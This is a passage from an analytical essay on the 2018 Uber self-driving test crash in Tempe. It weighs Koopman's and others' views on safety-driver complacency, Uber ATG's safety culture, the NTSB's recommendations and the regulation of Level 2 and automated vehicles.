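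The two sides disagreed at sentencing much as commentators had since 2018. Morrison, who asked for six months of unsupervised probation, said that once Uber put Vasquez in the car without a second employee, it "was not a question of if but when". The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", NHPR reported.

### Choice and complacency

Koopman argues that blaming only the driver does not prevent future crashes, and he remarked in 2018 that firing sleepy drivers fixes nothing. Uber ATG's records partly support him. It had dismissed nine operators for using their phones by February 2018, and Vasquez was looking at hers before the crash in March.

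However, a safety driver who streams a television show has much less excuse than one who gets sleepy or loses focus despite doing their best. Robohub's *Don’t watch TV while safety driving* (2018) treated the streaming as the driver's own misconduct and added that she appeared to have lied about it. The NTSB described her 26.5-second look as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". The stream started at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention cannot simply have drifted after a long spell of dull monitoring.

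Landsberg attributed the safety driver's behaviour to her having driven the route 73 times without a crash. On this view, her complacency built up over months, and by March she no longer felt that looking away was risky. Those 73 laps total about 820 miles, which is enough to persuade someone that a car can cope, even though it is far too little driving to show how the car handles rare events.

The safety driver's behaviour can have been both deliberate and predictable. The NTSB treated it as both, since it also called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Whether she acted deliberately matters to a court deciding whether to punish her, but for a company trying to prevent another death, it matters more that some drivers will make this choice and that a camera or a colleague can stop them. Koopman's argument is compatible with her conviction, but it suggests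 that convicting her did little to improve safety.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who writes for Visual Expert, thinks that even using the word "complacency" puts the blame on the wrong party. He agrees that Uber ATG set Vasquez up to fail, but points out that the NTSB quotes a definition of complacency as a kind of "self-satisfaction", which places the fault in her state of mind. He also calls the explanation circular, because investigators infer the complacency from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. He is willing to say only that dozens of uneventful laps lead people to stop watching.

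Green is right that "complacency" sounds like a character flaw, but the charge of circularity fails in this case. The camera recorded Vasquez looking away throughout the trip, including on a first lap that ended safely, so the evidence that she had stopped monitoring does not depend on the crash. Koopman and Osyk also rely on the explanation Green prefers, and their model requires only the share of failures a driver misses, whatever the cause is called.

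A more serious disagreement is over whether the safety driver's attention mattered at all. Green concluded that looking away "had no effect on the outcome", because very few people supervising such a reliable car would have avoided Herzberg even with their eyes on the road. If Green is right, better supervision of drivers would not have saved Herzberg, and the main lesson would be about the software and the disabled brakes after all.

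Green is right that the NTSB's estimate of 2 to 4 seconds to respond assumes an attentive driver, and that a driver made less alert by monitoring would be slower. But his conclusion is too strong, because even a slow reaction could have greatly improved Herzberg's chances of survival. Based on the braking that Tempe police measured, a driver who braked hard only one second before impact would have hit her at about 13 mph instead of 39.

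### The same problem in cars on sale

Many new cars put their owners in a position like Vasquez's. A Level 2 system controls steering and speed but needs constant human supervision. The NTSB had already found driver inattention and overreliance on automation behind two crashes involving such systems, in Florida in 2016 and in California in January 2018. As in the Tempe case, prosecutors have brought charges against the person behind the wheel. After a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in December 2019 and killed two people, they charged its driver with vehicular manslaughter.

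In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), Koopman applied his reasoning about test drivers to owners of Level 2 cars. He imagined a car that stops at only half of all stop signs. Its driver will be ready to brake at every sign, or will turn the system off. If the car instead stops at 999 signs in a row, hardly anyone will be ready to brake when it drives through the thousandth. He also thought that a car that stops at most red lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because the driver of the second car knows who is responsible for stopping.

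Koopman argued that telling people to pay attention will not solve automation complacency. A driver who has tuned out can need tens of seconds to understand what is happening on the road, while a routine drive can become a fatal crash within a few seconds. He therefore wants cars to have driver monitoring, such as cameras that track eye movements and detect phone use. He wants this to develop into what he calls attention management, in which the car would actively help the driver stay attentive and would not run the automation if the driver did not.

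Drivers can defeat such systems. Some have hung weights on the steering wheel to imitate a hand, and others have worn sunglasses or held a phone above the wheel so that a camera registers them as watching the road. Koopman accepts that manufacturers cannot prevent every form of misuse, but expects them to plan for the foreseeable ones. Attention management is a reasonable proposal, but he gives no figures for how well it works, so it remains unproven.

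When someone attributes a Level 2 crash to an inattentive driver, Koopman would ask whether the monitoring system noticed the inattention and whether the car then reduced the risk, such as by slowing down or coming to a safe stop. The test car in Tempe did neither, since nobody was watching its driver camera. The chime that Uber ATG added after the crash addresses only the first question, because the car does not slow down if the driver ignores it.

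## Safety culture and what Koopman asked of companies and regulators

Koopman's claim that a broken safety culture made the crash possible rests on what investigators found when they looked beyond the car and its driver. Nobody can observe a culture directly, so the NTSB examined how Uber ATG managed risk. Its yardstick was the safety management system (SMS), a formal programme that the Federal Aviation Administration promotes and other transport industries have adopted. An SMS has four parts, and the NTSB found failings at Uber ATG in all of them:

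| Part of an SMS | Purpose | Failings at Uber ATG |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets out methods, processes and responsibilities | No safety plan, and patchy use of the policies it had |
| Safety risk management | Works out which new or changed precautions the company needs | Too few backups for an ADS that was bound to make mistakes |
| Safety assurance | Checks that the precautions work and looks for new risks | Little oversight of safety drivers, despite the cameras |
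| Safety promotion | Trains staff and communicates with them | No individual sign-off on key policies, which supervisors applied only sporadically |

### Who was in charge of safety

Uber ATG had more than 1,000 employees but no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was responsible for both running the tests and judging whether they were too dangerous.

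According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the company had a technical "System Safety team" but no separate division or manager for operational safety. In Koopman's terms, people were working on the safety of the technology, but nobody was in charge of the safety of testing it. Instead of a safety plan, the company relied on Uber's general list of values, which included "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets."

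Uber ATG applied its drug-testing policy loosely. The policy called for tests before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after a crash, but the company gave pre-employment tests only to people who started in or before May 2017. Vasquez started in June and never took a drug test for the company. Her supervisor reached the scene soon after the crash but did not ask her to take one.

The NTSB found no sign that Vasquez was impaired, so the missing drug tests played no part in Herzberg's death. They are useful evidence of a poor safety culture because they show that the company neglected safety rules even where doing so did not contribute to the crash. If investigators had inferred a poor culture only from the lapses that led to the crash, blaming those lapses on the culture would have explained little.

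Other evidence is weaker. The NTSB criticised Uber ATG for putting its phone ban in a larger booklet without having drivers sign each policy separately. But Vasquez had signed a form promising to follow the whole booklet, and posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe warned against using phones at the wheel, so a separate signature would probably have changed nothing.

### The warning five days earlier

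Five days before Herzberg died, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving division, complained about the division's safety in an email to its head, other executives and lawyers. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) describes the 890-word email, which the news site The Information had made public. Miller urged the division to "work on establishing a culture rooted in safety". He wrote that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, that drivers rarely lost their jobs over repeated infractions, and that several drivers "appear to not have been properly vetted or trained".

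Miller wrote the email before the crash, so hindsight cannot have shaped it, and it is some of the best evidence for Koopman's diagnosis. Parts of it also match the NTSB's later finding that Uber ATG had kept half the drivers it caught using phones. Miller's complaint about training fits Vasquez less well, because the NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the ADS as factors.

Five days is too short to change a company's culture, so the crash does not prove that executives ignored Miller. But they could have cut back the driving at once. Uber said its internal safety review after the crash had covered the information in his email.

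### Why Koopman called culture "the point"

Koopman's December 2019 essay rejected the popular explanations for the crash and called safety culture "the point". He reasoned that any safety driver will make mistakes, so somebody has to plan for them. A company with a strong safety culture takes responsibility for checking whether its drivers are watching the road, and acts on what it learns. If the culture is weak, the company can install cameras but never review the video.

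For the same reason, he warned companies that an SMS is only part of a safety culture, and called it a "down-payment". Uber ATG already had a phone ban, a disciplinary policy and a drug-testing policy modelled on the federal rules for commercial drivers. All three would have looked good in an SMS manual, but the company did not apply them consistently.

However, safety culture is hard to prescribe, because an inspector can check that a camera works but not whether managers care about what it records. Koopman's advice is most useful where he asks for things outsiders can verify.

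Koopman congratulated the NTSB on "absolutely nailing this", even though it ranked culture below the driver's inattention, an explanation he had rejected. His praise fits the rest of the report much better than it fits that ranking. The NTSB built its analysis around Uber ATG's culture and the lack of requirements for road testing, and found that the culture "created conditions" that contributed to the driver's long distraction. None of its six recommendations was directed at drivers. At the hearing, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt told every company testing on public roads that the crash "was about you".

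The NTSB also aims to prevent crashes, so it is hard to reconcile the two just by saying that the NTSB was explaining this crash while Koopman was asking how to prevent the next one at another company. Koopman had good grounds to object to the NTSB's ranking, but he did not.

### An independent reanalysis

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), Carl Macrae, who studies organisational risk at Nottingham University Business School, collected 48 documents about the crash, from NTSB reports to press investigations. He coded the failures they described and grouped them into five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what the company knew and how it learned) and cultural.

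Macrae treats culture as one of five sources of risk. He classes the missing SMS and the lack of safety staff as organisational, and keeps "cultural" for values, beliefs and norms. Koopman's "safety culture" covers both, so much of their disagreement is about words. Macrae does differ from Koopman in treating the technology as a source of risk in its own right. Macrae's method classifies failures but does not measure how much each kind contributed, so it cannot test Koopman's view that culture mattered most.

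Macrae also argues that a company's culture gets built into its machines. Uber's former chief executive said in 2016 that if the company was not among the first to market with self-driving cars, "Uber is no longer a thing". According to press reports, a November 2017 rule allowed at most one "bad experience" per ride, and Uber ATG removed emergency braking from the ADS a few days later. On this account, Uber ATG limited braking partly because of pressure to make rides smooth, and not only because of the false alarms it blamed.

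If Macrae is right, Koopman set the software aside too quickly, because its design was evidence about the culture. But the evidence for the commercial pressure is weaker than the evidence for the missing safety plan. It comes largely from press reports, which make up 23 of the 48 documents. Macrae describes some of the reporting as contested and his theory as provisional.

Koopman's most practical conclusion is that a company should do only as much test driving as it can learn from. Uber ATG reportedly took days to review serious near misses, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement. Macrae quotes a manager who advised in the days before the crash, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

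### What Koopman wanted from Uber

When Uber ATG published its safety report in November 2018, Koopman called it perhaps the most thorough any developer had issued. He praised its emphasis on safety culture, its detail on the role and training of safety drivers, and its concrete safety goals.

Koopman was less impressed by the software process, which seemed to consist mainly of fixing bugs found in testing. The company's diagrams had no steps for requirements, architecture or design, and he knew of no field in which such a process would produce acceptable life-critical software. Uber ATG said it was working on a safety case, but he saw nothing resembling a formal one. He thought these problems would matter once the company removed its safety drivers. Until then, safety on the road would depend on the company's culture and on how well the drivers did their job.

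Koopman asked the company for several things that would let outsiders judge that:

- periodic report cards on whether it was carrying out its own plans and the reviewers' recommendations
- data on how often safety drivers got distracted, to show whether the new breaks and monitoring worked
- an independent monitor inside the company to check that staff followed procedures
- compliance with Pennsylvania's testing guidelines before it drove in Pittsburgh again

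Uber ATG met the last request, and Pennsylvania granted it a permit. It also partly met the third. According to the NTSB, the company set up a safety department under an experienced safety manager, moved driver training and operational safety into it, and made those teams independent of the developers. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. The request for distraction data was the most valuable of the four, because the data would have directly tested whether supervision was working.

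### What he wanted from the industry

A year later Koopman told every company testing cars on public roads to stop if it had no safety management system (SMS), but he was inconsistent about when testing could resume. In one place he asked for "a good start", and in another he told companies to stand down until they had an SMS in place. The stricter version could have halted a company's testing for years, since Uber ATG expected to need four to five years to implement its SMS fully. The looser version is workable, but someone has to judge what counts as a good start.

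Koopman wanted companies to follow Pennsylvania's guidelines, at a minimum, wherever they tested. The state published them in July 2018 with the Tempe crash in mind. Under the guidelines, developers should test first in simulation and on closed courses, train drivers in how the automated driving system works, and plan for fatigue and inattention. Above 25 mph, a company must either put a second person in the front of the car or give a lone driver enhanced training. The training option is weak because better driving skills do little to keep a person watching a reliable machine. In practice, all six developers testing in the state in 2019 used two people.

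Koopman also wanted the industry to stop using disengagement rates as its main measure. A disengagement occurs when the safety driver switches off the ADS during a drive or the ADS switches itself off, and California requires companies to report disengagements every year. He argued that the rate tracks the maturity of the technology rather than the safety of testing it, and that a driver who knows the company wants a low number may hesitate to take over. The NTSB repeated a related criticism from his paper with Osyk, that a developer could lower its rate by leaving the ADS on in riskier situations.

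Uber ATG's figures illustrate the first objection. Press reports cited by Macrae put its rate at one disengagement every one to three miles in the three weeks before the crash. That rate suggests a crude ADS, but it doesn't measure whether drivers were looking at their phones. It is also hard to reconcile with Koopman and Osyk's model, in which such frequent failures should keep a driver alert. Perhaps many of the disengagements came with a warning or needed no urgent response, so drivers learned to wait for the car to alert them, but the raw rate isn't enough to tell.

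### The NTSB's recommendations

In letters dated 11 December 2019, the NTSB (2019) sent out six recommendations and asked for replies within 90 days:

| Number | Recipient | Request |
|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing an ADS on public roads |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including how companies monitor their drivers |
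| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and driver inattention |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before granting a permit |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same two measures |
| H-19-52 | Uber ATG | Finish implementing its SMS |

Compliance was voluntary. NHTSA's guidance at the time listed twelve areas of safety and invited companies to describe their approach to each, but the agency did not evaluate what they sent. Koopman's congressional testimony in July 2023 suggests that H-19-47 was still unmet, because he listed voluntary self-assessments among the "current approaches" and called them wholly inadequate.

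Arizona's rules had a gap for test cars with a person inside. An order the governor issued 17 days before the crash required a company to send the state a written statement that it met certain basic conditions, but only if it tested cars with nobody inside. Uber ATG had a person in the car, so it only had to obey ordinary traffic law and sent no statement. When the NTSB adopted its report twenty months after the crash, the state had suspended Uber ATG's testing but left the requirements unchanged, so any other developer could still test there as Uber ATG had.

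Uber ATG expected to complete its safety management system by 2024, but in December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles. The recommendations to regulators mattered more in the long run because they would have covered every developer.

### The case for voluntary guidance

NHTSA said the voluntary reports were meant to encourage the industry to set its own norms and to build public trust through openness. Supporters can argue that fixed rules for a fast-changing technology would soon be out of date, and that delay would lead to more deaths if automated cars turn out safer than human drivers. Companies also complain about laws that vary from state to state. The NTSB conceded part of the case, accepting that regulators would struggle to devise a standard measure of how well an ADS perceives the road and noting that no comprehensive study had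 examined whether state rules on testing work.

However, the NTSB wanted someone to check that each company's plan included sensible precautions, such as monitoring the driver, rather than have NHTSA measure perception. By late 2019, only 16 companies had submitted voluntary reports, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. SAE, an engineering standards body, had published guidelines in 2015 on training and overseeing test drivers, but no law required Uber ATG to follow them.

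### From advice to law

In 2019 Koopman mostly asked companies to change voluntarily, but in July 2023 he proposed to a House subcommittee that federal law require automated vehicles to meet the industry's own safety standards, including the SAE guidelines on road testing and his own UL 4600. He also wanted a mandatory safety management system and wider reporting of crashes, traffic violations and hard braking.

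Koopman opposed any federal law that would stop states and cities from regulating how automated vehicles drive. San Francisco's fire department had recorded dozens of incidents with robotaxis, including some in which they blocked fire engines, but under state law the city had no power to respond. He also wanted the law to hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human driver and to make the manufacturer responsible for any breach.

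Koopman answered the claim that regulation stifles innovation with the example of Mercedes-Benz. He said the company had launched a car whose driver could look away from the road, and had launched it first in Europe because a European regulation let the company certify it in advance. This is only one example, but it shows that rules can help a company by making clear what it has to do.

Koopman also told Congress that robotaxis had driven only one to three million miles, and that nobody could say whether they caused fewer deaths than human drivers until they had driven about 100 million. That argument is now out of date because Waymo alone has since passed that distance. But it concerned cars without drivers, so the new mileage has no bearing on how companies should supervise test drivers.

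The weak point of Koopman's proposal is that companies would certify their own compliance. A company that neglects its drug-testing policy could just as easily neglect a standard it claims to follow. Koopman also called for independent oversight and access to the courts, but the NTSB's plan, in which experts review an application before testing begins, would be more likely to catch such a company before it hurt someone.

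### The Level 2 loophole

In his 2026 essay on Level 2 systems, Koopman pointed out that many state laws cover automation only at Level 3 and above. On the road, a Level 2 car looks much the same as a Level 4 test car with a safety driver, since in both a machine drives while a person watches. The difference is what the manufacturer says it intends the finished product to be, so a company can avoid regulation by declaring its system Level 2. Koopman calls this the "Level 2 loophole". He worried that a company could even claim Level 2 status for a car with nobody inside, on the grounds that a remote supervisor was watching it, perhaps along with nine other cars.

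Uber had made a similar argument before the crash. According to Macrae, Uber claimed in 2016 that California's rules on self-driving cars should not apply to its vehicles because they needed a human at the controls at all times. California revoked Uber's licences, and the company chose Arizona for testing partly because the state regulated little.

Koopman proposes regulating cars by what they do. He would extend the rules for autonomous vehicles to Level 2 systems advanced enough to pass for robotaxis, and to any car whose motion someone can control through a remote link. The first test would cover a car like the one in Tempe, but regulators would have to decide how advanced a system must be to qualify. The second is easy to apply but may be too broad, since it could cover an ordinary car that its owner can summon from a parking space by phone.
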